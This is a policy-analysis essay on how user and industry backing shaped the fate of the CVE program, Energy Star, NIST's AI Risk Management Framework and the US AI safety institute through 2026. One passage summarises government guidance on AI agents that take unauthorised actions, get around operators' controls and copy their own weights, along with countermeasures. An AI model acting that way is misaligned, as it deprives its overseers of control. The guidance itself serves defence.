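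More than 530 organizations, including software companies, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies, can assign CVE numbers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, runs the central operation under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the program's only federal sponsor. The organizations' work therefore depended on CISA renewing that contract.

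### The contract that nearly lapsed

On April 15, 2025, a letter became public in which MITRE warned CVE's board that the contract would expire the next day. Security professionals reacted at once. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that losing CVE would be "like tearing out the card catalog from every library at once," in a post quoted by eSecurity Planet. That night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months. The contract was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record, and also covered related programs.

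CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* describes the extension as a last-minute reversal. MITRE thanked the security community for its "overwhelming support." But a CISA official later said a broad review of contracts had only delayed the renewal. If that is right, nobody had decided to end CVE, and the protest at most led an official to sign sooner an extension the contract already allowed. The protest and the deadline came within a day of each other, so the timing is consistent with both accounts.

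Users also began preparing for another lapse. Members of CVE's board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to reduce the program's reliance on a single government. The Stack reported that Luxembourg's computer incident center had launched a decentralized system for numbering flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep assigning them if the central operation failed.

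These plans gave CISA a reason to take the program more seriously, but the users had little to gain from carrying them out, because two competing lists would bring back the problem of matching names that CVE was meant to solve. The European Union's cybersecurity agency runs its own vulnerability database, but in August 2026 one of its officials stressed that the database relies on CVE numbers. The agency has taken a larger role within CVE and now supervises some of the European organizations that assign the numbers. Some Europeans remain uneasy about depending on a US contract, and there has reportedly been discussion of referring to a European identifier in an EU law on the security of digital products.

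### More secure money, little control

In early 2026 CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract. According to sources in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CVE used to compete for whatever was left over in CISA's budget and now has a protected place in it. The CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans. Pete Allor, a co-founder and CVE board member, asked, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?"

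The contract's value is secret even from the board. One member repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE refused. The board mostly advises, while MITRE makes the final decisions. CISA holds only three of the board's 24 seats, but runZero, a security company, argues that CISA already has outsized influence because it pays for everything. Users could help save CVE without gaining much say in how it works. A security team that dislikes the secrecy still needs CVE numbers every day, so it cannot easily stop using them in protest.

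Two House Democrats proposed writing CVE into law, with its policies set by a 15-member board that would include seats for industry, researchers and foreign governments. The House Rules Committee did not allow a vote on the proposal in July 2026. Lindsey Cerkovnik, the CISA official whose office helped to oversee CVE, thought legal recognition could help to preserve support but worried that detailed rules would make the program slow to adapt. For example, CISA had just announced a pilot that lets selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their own models find, and the program might need some leaders with AI expertise.

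CVE kept its operator and its place as the common reference, but CISA has had budget cuts, staff reductions and changes of leadership. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Cerkovnik was also about to leave. CISA had published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) found experts skeptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress.

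### Letters, committees and deadlines

Letters probably helped Energy Star in Congress after failing to persuade the EPA. BOMA credits two Republicans, Representative Mike Simpson and Senator Susan Collins, who were senior members of the committees that wrote the spending law. The manufacturers' association, NAM, credits its own advocacy in *ENERGY STAR Program Gets EPA Funding for FY2026*, though lobbying groups have an incentive to claim credit. Both explanations could be right, because the business groups needed to persuade only a few well-placed legislators, and those legislators could point to employers who wanted the program.

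A long list of signatures was probably not enough to save Energy Star, since AHRQ had one too and still could not use most of its money. Energy Star also had support from real estate and construction, industries to which Trump has longstanding ties. It cost only about 25 cents a year per American household, and no industry seems to have campaigned to end it. Most calls to end or privatize it came from conservative and libertarian groups, which had no sales at stake.

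The law may have protected Energy Star as much as the lobbying did. The official who announced the program's end exempted work required by statute, and the transfer agreement published by EPA (2026) cites a statute on Energy Star. Closing the program outright might have led to a lawsuit even if nobody had written letters to defend it. CVE had no such legal protection, but keeping it open required only a signature, while Energy Star's supporters had to wait eight months for Congress to act.

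The harm would also have appeared at different speeds. Security teams could have expected trouble soon after CVE stopped issuing numbers, because people find new flaws every day. Energy Star could have lost much of its staff while its label stayed on refrigerators in stores. Manufacturers had sales and marketing to protect, so they had reason to keep lobbying through months of budget negotiations. Most security professionals had no product advantage to lose, but they all faced the same disruption on the same day. People who use NIST's AI guidance also share a reference, though their work would not stop immediately if NIST withdrew it.

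## NIST and the people who use its AI standards

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. Companies have written compliance programs around it, auditors check their clients against it, and state legislators have cited it. NIST also houses the US AI safety institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The framework has far more users than the tests do, so supporters of the tests might hope these users will defend both.

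NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An insurer that wants a model to estimate the cost of claims would govern it by making an executive responsible for it, and map its risks by working out whom a wrong estimate could hurt. The insurer would then measure how often the model is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often about some customers than others. It would manage the risk by fixing the model, limiting its use or giving it up. The insurer can do all of this from the published text without contacting NIST.

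### How the Cybersecurity Framework gained users

NIST had built up a similar group of users before. In 2013 President Obama ordered it to draw up a Cybersecurity Framework for critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Companies helped write the framework, which was voluntary, and NIST published the first version in February 2014. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30 percent of American organizations used the framework in 2015 and expected 50 percent to use it by 2020, though some of these organizations may have borrowed little more than its vocabulary.

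Governments then added reasons to use the framework. In 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to use it to manage their cybersecurity risks. A 2018 Ohio law gave companies whose security programs conform to the framework, or to certain other standards, a defense against some lawsuits over stolen data, and Utah passed a similar law in 2021. A company that had adopted the framework as good practice now had a legal reason to keep following it, and its consultants could sell the same advice to their next client. This is the kind of policy feedback Pierson described, and much of it required no spending by NIST.

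### What the AI framework's users would lose

Among the users of NIST's AI framework, companies with AI compliance programs have probably spent the most. They have trained staff, written policies and made promises to customers, and they would keep all of that if NIST's AI team disbanded. But the framework would no longer be updated, so over several years it would become a worse fit for the AI systems these companies use.

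Auditors and sellers of compliance software need a standard that their clients recognize. They would suffer more than their clients if people stopped trusting NIST's framework, but they could use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, instead.

Standards committees would notice sooner, because NIST's staff do some of the committees' work. In a pilot, the staff write early drafts of AI standards, publish them for comment and plan to pass them on to the bodies that adopt standards (NIST, 2026). More than 1,700 people registered for a webinar on international AI standards in March 2026. That shows interest, although registering takes much less effort than lobbying Congress.

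State laws give the framework some legal weight. Under a Texas AI law passed in 2025, a company accused of a violation can defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the framework, or with another recognized framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, offered a similar defense. These laws give companies a reason to follow the documents but little reason to defend the people who write them, because the existing version would remain the latest if NIST never published another.

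Federal contractors depend heavily on NIST's security rules, which many defense contracts require them to follow. The AI framework does not bind contractors in the same way, so if NIST's AI work stopped, they would mainly lose early warning of what agencies might later require.

The members of NIST's AI consortium are closest to the agency. NIST founded the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations, and it had over 290 members by March 2026. Members sign a research agreement and contribute expertise. They can influence guidance before NIST publishes it and learn what the agency is planning, and they would lose both advantages if the consortium closed.

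For most of these users, the loss would come slowly and would consist of documents that NIST has not yet written. A company could follow an old AI framework for years before anyone complained. AHCPR's defenders had a similar problem in 1995.

Users also have little reason to fight over what the guidance contains. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework and a "re-envisioned" consortium among its coming projects. Wired had reported a year earlier that a new agreement for consortium members dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the work expected of them. A company can accept such changes, since guidance that covers fewer risks is easier to follow. The people most likely to suffer from a biased model have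 more at stake, but most have probably never heard of the framework.

### The letter of April 2024

In April 2024 more than 80 organizations asked Congress to give NIST the $48 million it had requested for AI work in fiscal 2025, including funding for the new US AI safety institute. They also expressed concern about cuts in the budget Congress had just passed. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped lead the effort, the other leaders were BSA, a software industry association; Public Knowledge, a consumer group; and two AI policy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety.

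The signatories resemble the mixed coalitions that Carpenter found behind successful agencies. They included Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mastercard, the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Retail Federation and several universities. Some had a direct commercial interest, such as BABL AI, which audits AI systems, and Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks. Of the best-known frontier developers, OpenAI signed but Anthropic and Google did not. Other letters that year asked Congress to give the US institute a basis in law.

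The letter did not win NIST a larger research budget. Congress gave NIST's laboratories $857.2 million for 2025, the same as in 2024, so any extra money for AI had to come from their other research. But supporters usually find it easier to stop a cut than to win an increase, so the request was a demanding test of their influence.

### The staff cuts of 2025

Early in 2025 NIST fired 73 probationary employees, and others left as the administration shrank the federal workforce. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the account for its laboratories had 2,675 positions in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026, a drop of 8 percent. The hours worked in 2025 equaled only 2,218 full-time jobs, so many of the eliminated positions were probably already empty.

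The AI program grew from 81 positions to 93, while every other research program in the account lost positions. It still had trouble using its money. Congress provided $51 million for AI in 2025, but NIST committed only $38.2 million that year and planned to commit $70 million in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* raised the more general question of whether agencies that had lost staff could carry out the research Congress had funded.

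### What Congress restored

The administration asked for deep cuts to NIST two years in a row. For 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million, about $325 million less than in 2025. The administration justified this cut on grounds unrelated to AI, complaining that NIST had funded curricula promoting "a radical climate agenda," according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. For 2027, it called the proposed cuts necessary to end "wasteful spending," according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

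Figures that Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, presented in March, and that Gates and Szakal updated in June, show how Congress responded:

| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Help for small manufacturers | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
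| Manufacturing research institutes | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Buildings and maintenance | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| **Total** | **1,157.0** | **831.9** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** |

The House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) reports that Trump signed the 2026 amounts into law on January 23. The same package saved Energy Star. The total was more than twice the administration's request, but 96 percent of the increase over 2025 was earmarks, which members of Congress direct to projects in their own states and districts. Congress restored $137 million of the $150 million that the administration had wanted to cut from the laboratories.

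The AI framework's users deserve little of the credit for this, because Congress rejected cuts at other science agencies too. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* notes that the administration asked for $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2026 and Congress provided $8.75 billion. ASME saw this as bipartisan support for research in general. NSF doesn't write an AI risk framework, so Congress probably had broader reasons than compliance departments' wish to keep the one they use.

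The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers, is a better example of a program protected by its users. State money and fees match its federal funding. The administration proposed ending it in both 2026 and 2027. Congress kept it at $175 million for 2026, and the House bill for 2027 would do so again. The same bill would give NIST's laboratories 14 percent less than in 2026, and slightly less than the administration requested. Members of Congress can visit a factory that one of the centers has helped, but they would find it much harder to point to a local company that would fail without a better way of measuring AI.

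Even so, everyday use may have led the administration to propose smaller cuts to some programs. Compared with the inflation-adjusted 2026 budget, its 2027 request would cut quantum research by 32 percent and biotechnology by 35 percent, although the administration calls both fields critical. It would cut cybersecurity and privacy by only 5 percent and would not cut measurement services. Companies rely on NIST's security guidance and measurements in their daily work. But the administration may simply have cared more about security, since it planned to end the manufacturing centers even though they had many users.

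NIST's funding for 2027 is still undecided. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides $1.1 billion for NIST. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the Senate also proposed modest increases for NSF and NASA's science programs, in contrast to the House. Agencies are running on temporary funding until December 11, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

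Science advocates are asking for stronger protective language in the law as well as more money. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that without such language, the administration can still delay or redirect research money, which is a reasonable fear after what happened at AHRQ.

### Support for documents and support for testing

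NIST's AI budget for 2026 was $56 million, of which the US institute got $11 million. The rest paid for other AI work, much of it research, standards and guidance from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. For 2027 the administration asked for $73 million for AI, which was the only NIST program for which it sought more than an inflation adjustment. The institute would get $27 million, and the other AI work would go from $45 million to $46 million.

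The increase would therefore go to testing. NIST planned to spend $11 million of it on rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million on research and published evaluations. It would create 34 positions, including two for senior specialists in cyberattacks and one for an "AI standards architect." NIST expected the money to raise the number of published test reports on frontier models from four to eight in 2027. In its justification, NIST mentions chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and American dominance of the market, but not companies that need help with compliance.

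Most framework users have no obvious need for this work. The insurer in the earlier example wants to know whether a model misjudges claims, not whether an unreleased model could help design a pathogen. The main users of the test results are the developers and a group of federal agencies that includes the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. NIST says its agreements with frontier developers give its testers privileged access to models before and after release, and provide for confidential sharing of results. Because outside companies do not see these results, they cannot easily come to depend on them.

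The US institute writes guidance as well as running tests, so the two kinds of work are not completely separate. It has published draft advice on running automated evaluations and an account of how attackers can hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. It received about 400 submissions when it asked for comments on the security of such agents. A company that deploys agents might reasonably want the institute to keep testing them, since the testing makes its advice worth reading. This is probably the strongest link between the framework's users and the tests, but it covers only the findings the institute publishes.

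A campaign by the framework's users could succeed without protecting the testing work. Congress could keep funding standards and consortium meetings, which are what most of the users want, while the testers lost their computing budget or their access to models.

### A public testing service

In July 2026 NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary platform that could give more people a reason to care about testing. A data provider, such as a research laboratory, submits a dataset that nobody else can access and a task for models to perform on it, and a model provider submits a model. NIST then runs the models on the data and publishes their scores. Because the data stay secret, developers cannot train their models on the answers. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the environment as an isolated testbed. According to NIST's announcement,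 the first three tasks involve analyzing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Closing AITE would hurt its users more than ending updates to the framework would hurt the framework's readers. A company can still follow guidance from 2023, but a ranking of models soon goes out of date. A genomics laboratory that wants to know how well next year's models read its images will need someone to test them. The laboratory could pay a private firm to do this, but its competitors might not trust the result. They can accept NIST's scores more easily because NIST sells no models.

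AITE is still very small. NIST (2026) says in its road map that the platform started with three tasks and results from a single model, and that the first phase will add only a very limited number of others. NIST eventually aims for hundreds of tasks, if it has the capacity and enough people take part. A NIST division separate from the US institute runs AITE, and none of the first three tasks involves the dangers that the institute looks for. People who come to value AITE might defend NIST's testing in general, or only AITE.

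Other projects could widen NIST's audience. NIST has centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure, where many firms may not see themselves as part of the AI industry (NIST, 2026). In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft guide for organizations that want to assess AI systems themselves. The guide may be useful to many of them, but like the risk framework, it is a document they could keep using without NIST.

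### What the US institute gains from NIST

Supporters of the present arrangement can answer that the US institute doesn't need every framework user to want its tests. Being part of NIST gives it respectability and allies that it might not win alone. NIST does not regulate, and companies have worked with it for decades on measurements and standards. The National Retail Federation had a plausible reason to sign a letter about NIST's AI work in 2024. It is harder to imagine retailers lobbying for a separate office that tested whether unreleased models could help build weapons.

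Statements from February 2026 support this view. *Future of AI Innovation*, published by Senator Young's office (2026), collects comments from several groups that endorsed a Senate bill to authorize the US institute. The Software & Information Industry Association, a member of the consortium, praised the institute's work with industry and universities and the government's "singular convening power." It also complained that Britain's institute had ten times the staff and funding. The association's members have an obvious use for standards, and because one agency handles both standards and security testing, the association asked for stronger work on both in the same statement. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, also cited both voluntary standards and safety mechanisms in its endorsement.

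The arrangement also exposes the US institute to NIST's troubles. If the House's lower figure for the laboratories became law, the institute would have to compete with work on atomic clocks and fire research for a smaller budget. Attacks on NIST over matters unrelated to AI, such as climate curricula, also affect the institute.

The argument was probably strongest in 2024, when the testers had little to show and NIST's reputation could get people to listen to them. By 2026 the administration wanted to cut funding for most of NIST but more than double the institute's budget. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) explains that only AI would gain under the request and almost everything else would shrink. The institute now seemed to have stronger support than NIST as a whole, at least within the administration.

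## The US AI safety institute, 2023 to 2026: what developers' support protected

The Trump administration asked Congress to more than double the institute's budget. In the same year, the White House removed the institute's director after four days, halted some of its publications and began to draw its senior staff closer to itself. The frontier developers whose models the institute tests had twice asked Congress to give it a permanent legal basis. Its history is therefore a fairly direct test of what an agency gains from the support of the companies it examines.

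### An institute without a law

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international AI safety summit in Britain. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, and it started with a budget of $10 million. The institute was based on an executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. After that, it continued because the Commerce Department chose to keep it.

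The institute could not demand to see a model either. On August 29, 2024, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff test their models before and after release. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so an outsider who tests it is partly measuring how well the refusals work. To find out what the model can do, testers need a version with those safeguards switched off, which only the developer can provide if it keeps the model on its own computers. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a comparison for which the American and British institutes tested leading US models in this way.

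Developers got something in return. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, a post about its own later agreement, Microsoft welcomed the government's expertise and hoped that joint work would build "public trust and confidence in advanced AI systems." But developers' reasons to fight for the institute were much weaker, because no sale depended on it. A drug company loses revenue every month that FDA takes over a review, whereas an AI developer could release a model on schedule whether or not the institute had finished, or even started, testing it.

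### Two letters to Congress

In July 2024 more than 45 organizations asked the leaders of the Senate and House committees responsible for NIST to write the institute into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, sent the letter a few days before the Senate committee planned to consider a bill (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta signed it, but Anthropic and Google did not. The signatories argued that the institute let companies of every size contribute to AI standards and that businesses would adopt AI sooner if they trusted it. They presented NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage.

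SIIA (2024) published a second letter, sent to the leaders of both chambers on October 21. Its 66 signatories this time included Anthropic and Google, along with companies outside the AI business such as Lockheed Martin, Cisco and Samsung. Committees in both chambers had approved bills by then, and the signatories wanted a final version before the end of the year. They now put more weight on foreign competition, warning that other countries were founding their own institutes and might write the rules. Elon Musk's xAI signed neither letter.

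Trump won the election two weeks later, and Congress adjourned without passing a law. The coalition failed even though it was about as broad as a technology coalition gets and almost nobody seems to have campaigned against it. One likely reason is that the signatories lost nothing when Congress didn't act. The institute stayed open in January, the agreements still applied, and no company lost a customer. CVE's users, by contrast, faced a contract that would expire the next day. Signing also takes little effort, so the sixty-six signatures show that many organizations agreed with the proposal, but not that any of them put it ahead of the other things they wanted from Congress that autumn.

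### The first renaming

The new administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris early in 2025. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported at the end of May that the institute would be renamed and that a draft announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name that omitted "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

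According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that national security had too long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never had the power to limit them. The Commerce Department now described the institute as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. It also told the institute to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Guarding against foreign regulation clearly benefits the developers, although nothing public shows that they asked for it.

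*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie, reports that ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the survival of the core mission reflected support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. ARI had an interest in this explanation because it had organized the July letter. The explanation is still reasonable, because an office can hardly serve as the industry's point of contact if the industry does not want to talk to it. But the administration also had uses for the institute that had little to do with the letters. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the institute seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations and analysis of global competition. In September the institute published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

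### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, to run the institute. The White House had Burns removed after four days in the job. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only then realized that Burns had worked at Anthropic. The company and the administration were in court at the time, because Anthropic had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

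Testing frontier models all but requires experience at a frontier developer. The institute's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. Burns's experience was a problem because of the particular company it came from. A regulated industry as a whole can be a useful ally, but one company's quarrel with the president can harm an agency that hires from that company.

Chris Fall took over a week later. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the old ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The institute now had agreements with five developers, up from two. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering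 requiring clearance for new models before release. The companies must have begun negotiating before those reports, but the prospect of compulsory clearance would have made voluntary testing look more attractive.

Later in May the department deleted the description of the three new agreements from its website. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with the institute said the testing continued.

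### The June order and the halt to publication

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency that pays for CVE, to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. They would also decide which models count as "covered frontier models," and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, down from a reported 90 days in an earlier draft.

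The institute had already been testing frontier models for dangerous cyber abilities, and some officials complained that the order gave the same job to a new group. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had also told the institute to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, in which the order was a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was one of the officials who told the institute to pause its reports.

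The order and the institute's tests had little to do with the largest decisions of that summer. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The institute appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but nobody in the government was required to heed the testers. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Lutnick, the chief of staff and several business leaders.

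The best-documented protest against the halt came from a Republican senator, Ted Budd of North Carolina. Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on June 26. He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let the institute keep working alongside the agency and, "to the extent possible," publish. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

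### What the institute still publishes

The halt was only partial. On July 17 the institute released an assessment, finished only nine days earlier, of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable one whose weights anyone could download, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. The joint study with Britain, released on July 23, covered Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's list of the institute's publications also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

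These reports contain much more about Chinese models than about American ones. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models, which the text does not name, got to step 28.5. A company choosing software can learn that Kimi K3 is weaker than its American rivals, but not which rival would be most useful to a criminal. The GLM-5.2 assessment does name two American models for comparison, one from December 2025 and one from February 2026, but developers already had newer ones.

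Outsiders cannot count the reports that the halt prevented. Judging by NIST's list, even before the halt the institute had mostly published assessments of Chinese models since 2025. Its public pre-release tests of named American models are from 2024. In its budget request for 2027, NIST promised to publish twice as many reports on frontier models, and the administration has not explained how this fits with the instruction to pause.

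The institute also kept writing guidance. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, which deals with AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take and get around their operators' controls. The three agencies advise developers to restrict each agent's network access, to watch for channels through which an agent could copy its own weights, and to build ways to shut agents down quickly. This work is very close to the original mission of the office, which had lost the word "safety" from its name sixteen months earlier. All ten recommended practices are voluntary, including the last two, which are to notify the government of such incidents and to share information publicly.

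The institute's newest publication is a draft on measuring "uplift," or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The institute released the draft on November 24 and will take comments until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, also became the institute's acting director. Officials told reporters that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. By early November it had not named one.

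In August the White House finished the framework for voluntary testing that the June order required, and briefed developers on it in private. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Forlini (2026) reported on the day of the briefing, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the administration would not publish it. More than a month later CBS News found that it was still secret. Unlike the largest developers, smaller companies and the public therefore did not know what the government would test.

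The institute got its third name that autumn. Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*), so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The renaming seems to have changed nothing else. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate AI policy.

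On October 12 the technology news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier, which would have been around when Burns was removed. If the plan went ahead, the officials in charge of the tests would answer to an official who had told the institute to stop publishing them.

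*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, gave a second account. Two former officials said that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request. Some critics feared that officials might change or soften findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being near the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. Formally, nothing has changed, and NIST still describes the institute as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director.

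### What survived

| | Early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open under a third name, still without a statute | Kept |
| Budget | About $10 million a year in appropriations, as in 2024, plus a temporary loan | Kept, but no growth |
| Mandate | Unclassified tests, Chinese models, guidance and contact with industry; other agencies lead the classified cyber tests | Partly lost, partly extended |
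| Independence | No permanent director, limits on publication, informal reporting to the White House | Mostly lost |

The institute's budget figures vary with what people count. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, and NIST's budget documents show $11 million for 2026. Transformer puts the total at about $15 million, because the institute also borrowed $10 million from a federal technology fund to spend over two years. Apart from the borrowed money, which it may have to repay, the institute has had little more to spend than in 2024, while the number of developers it has agreements with has grown from two to five. Its British counterpart has several times as much money. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, but Congress has not yet passed the spending bill.

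The change to the mandate separates classified from unclassified work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the institute leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. As models become more dangerous, officials will probably want to classify more of the results, so the institute's share of the work may shrink even if no one amends its mandate.

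The institute's independence is harder to judge. Nothing public shows that anyone has altered a finding, and critics worry about what might happen. But the White House decided who could lead the institute based on a candidate's past employer, and an official outside the Commerce Department could stop its reports. If the institute's independence were secure, it would have had some way to resist at least one of these.

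### What developers did in 2026

No frontier developer seems to have protested in public when the institute lost its director or its freedom to publish. OpenAI came closest when it called for a stronger institute in early June, and the Associated Press reports that by August it had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. But Gizmodo dates the June call to the week before news of the halt, so OpenAI was not reacting to it. Publicly, the companies otherwise kept cooperating. Three of them joined within weeks of Burns's removal, and Anthropic, Burns's former employer, accepted a revised agreement.

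The developers may have objected in private. Their representatives met White House officials in August to hear about the testing framework, and their leaders met Trump at the end of September. But they also had good reasons to be careful. By the summer the government had restricted two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's, and a company waiting for permission to sell its main product will not want to antagonize the government over a $10 million office. It was especially hard for Anthropic to defend Burns, because its support would have confirmed what the White House suspected.

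The simplest explanation for developers' silence is that they lost very little. They still had a point of contact, and their agreements provide for sharing results confidentially. Public reports are useful mainly to others, such as customers, independent researchers and competitors, and are a nuisance to a developer whose model does badly. A company could sincerely want the institute to have more staff and better tests and not mind if the results stayed private. This also fits the two letters of 2024, whose signatories asked for a legal basis and adequate resources and praised NIST's voluntary approach.

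Senator Budd argued for publication on behalf of users, the researchers and businesses that had not organized to speak for themselves. Three weeks after his letter, the institute published its assessment of GLM-5.2. The letter may have helped a little, but the administration had its own reasons to publicize the weaknesses of Chinese models, and results for American models did not reappear.

### Three explanations for survival

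Low cost is the least informative explanation for the institute's survival, though the easiest to accept. The institute's $10 million was less than 1 percent of NIST's budget in 2025, so closing it would have saved almost nothing. At most, this led people looking for savings to look elsewhere. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment although it was also cheap. Low cost also cannot explain why the administration kept giving the institute new tasks and asked for a much larger budget.

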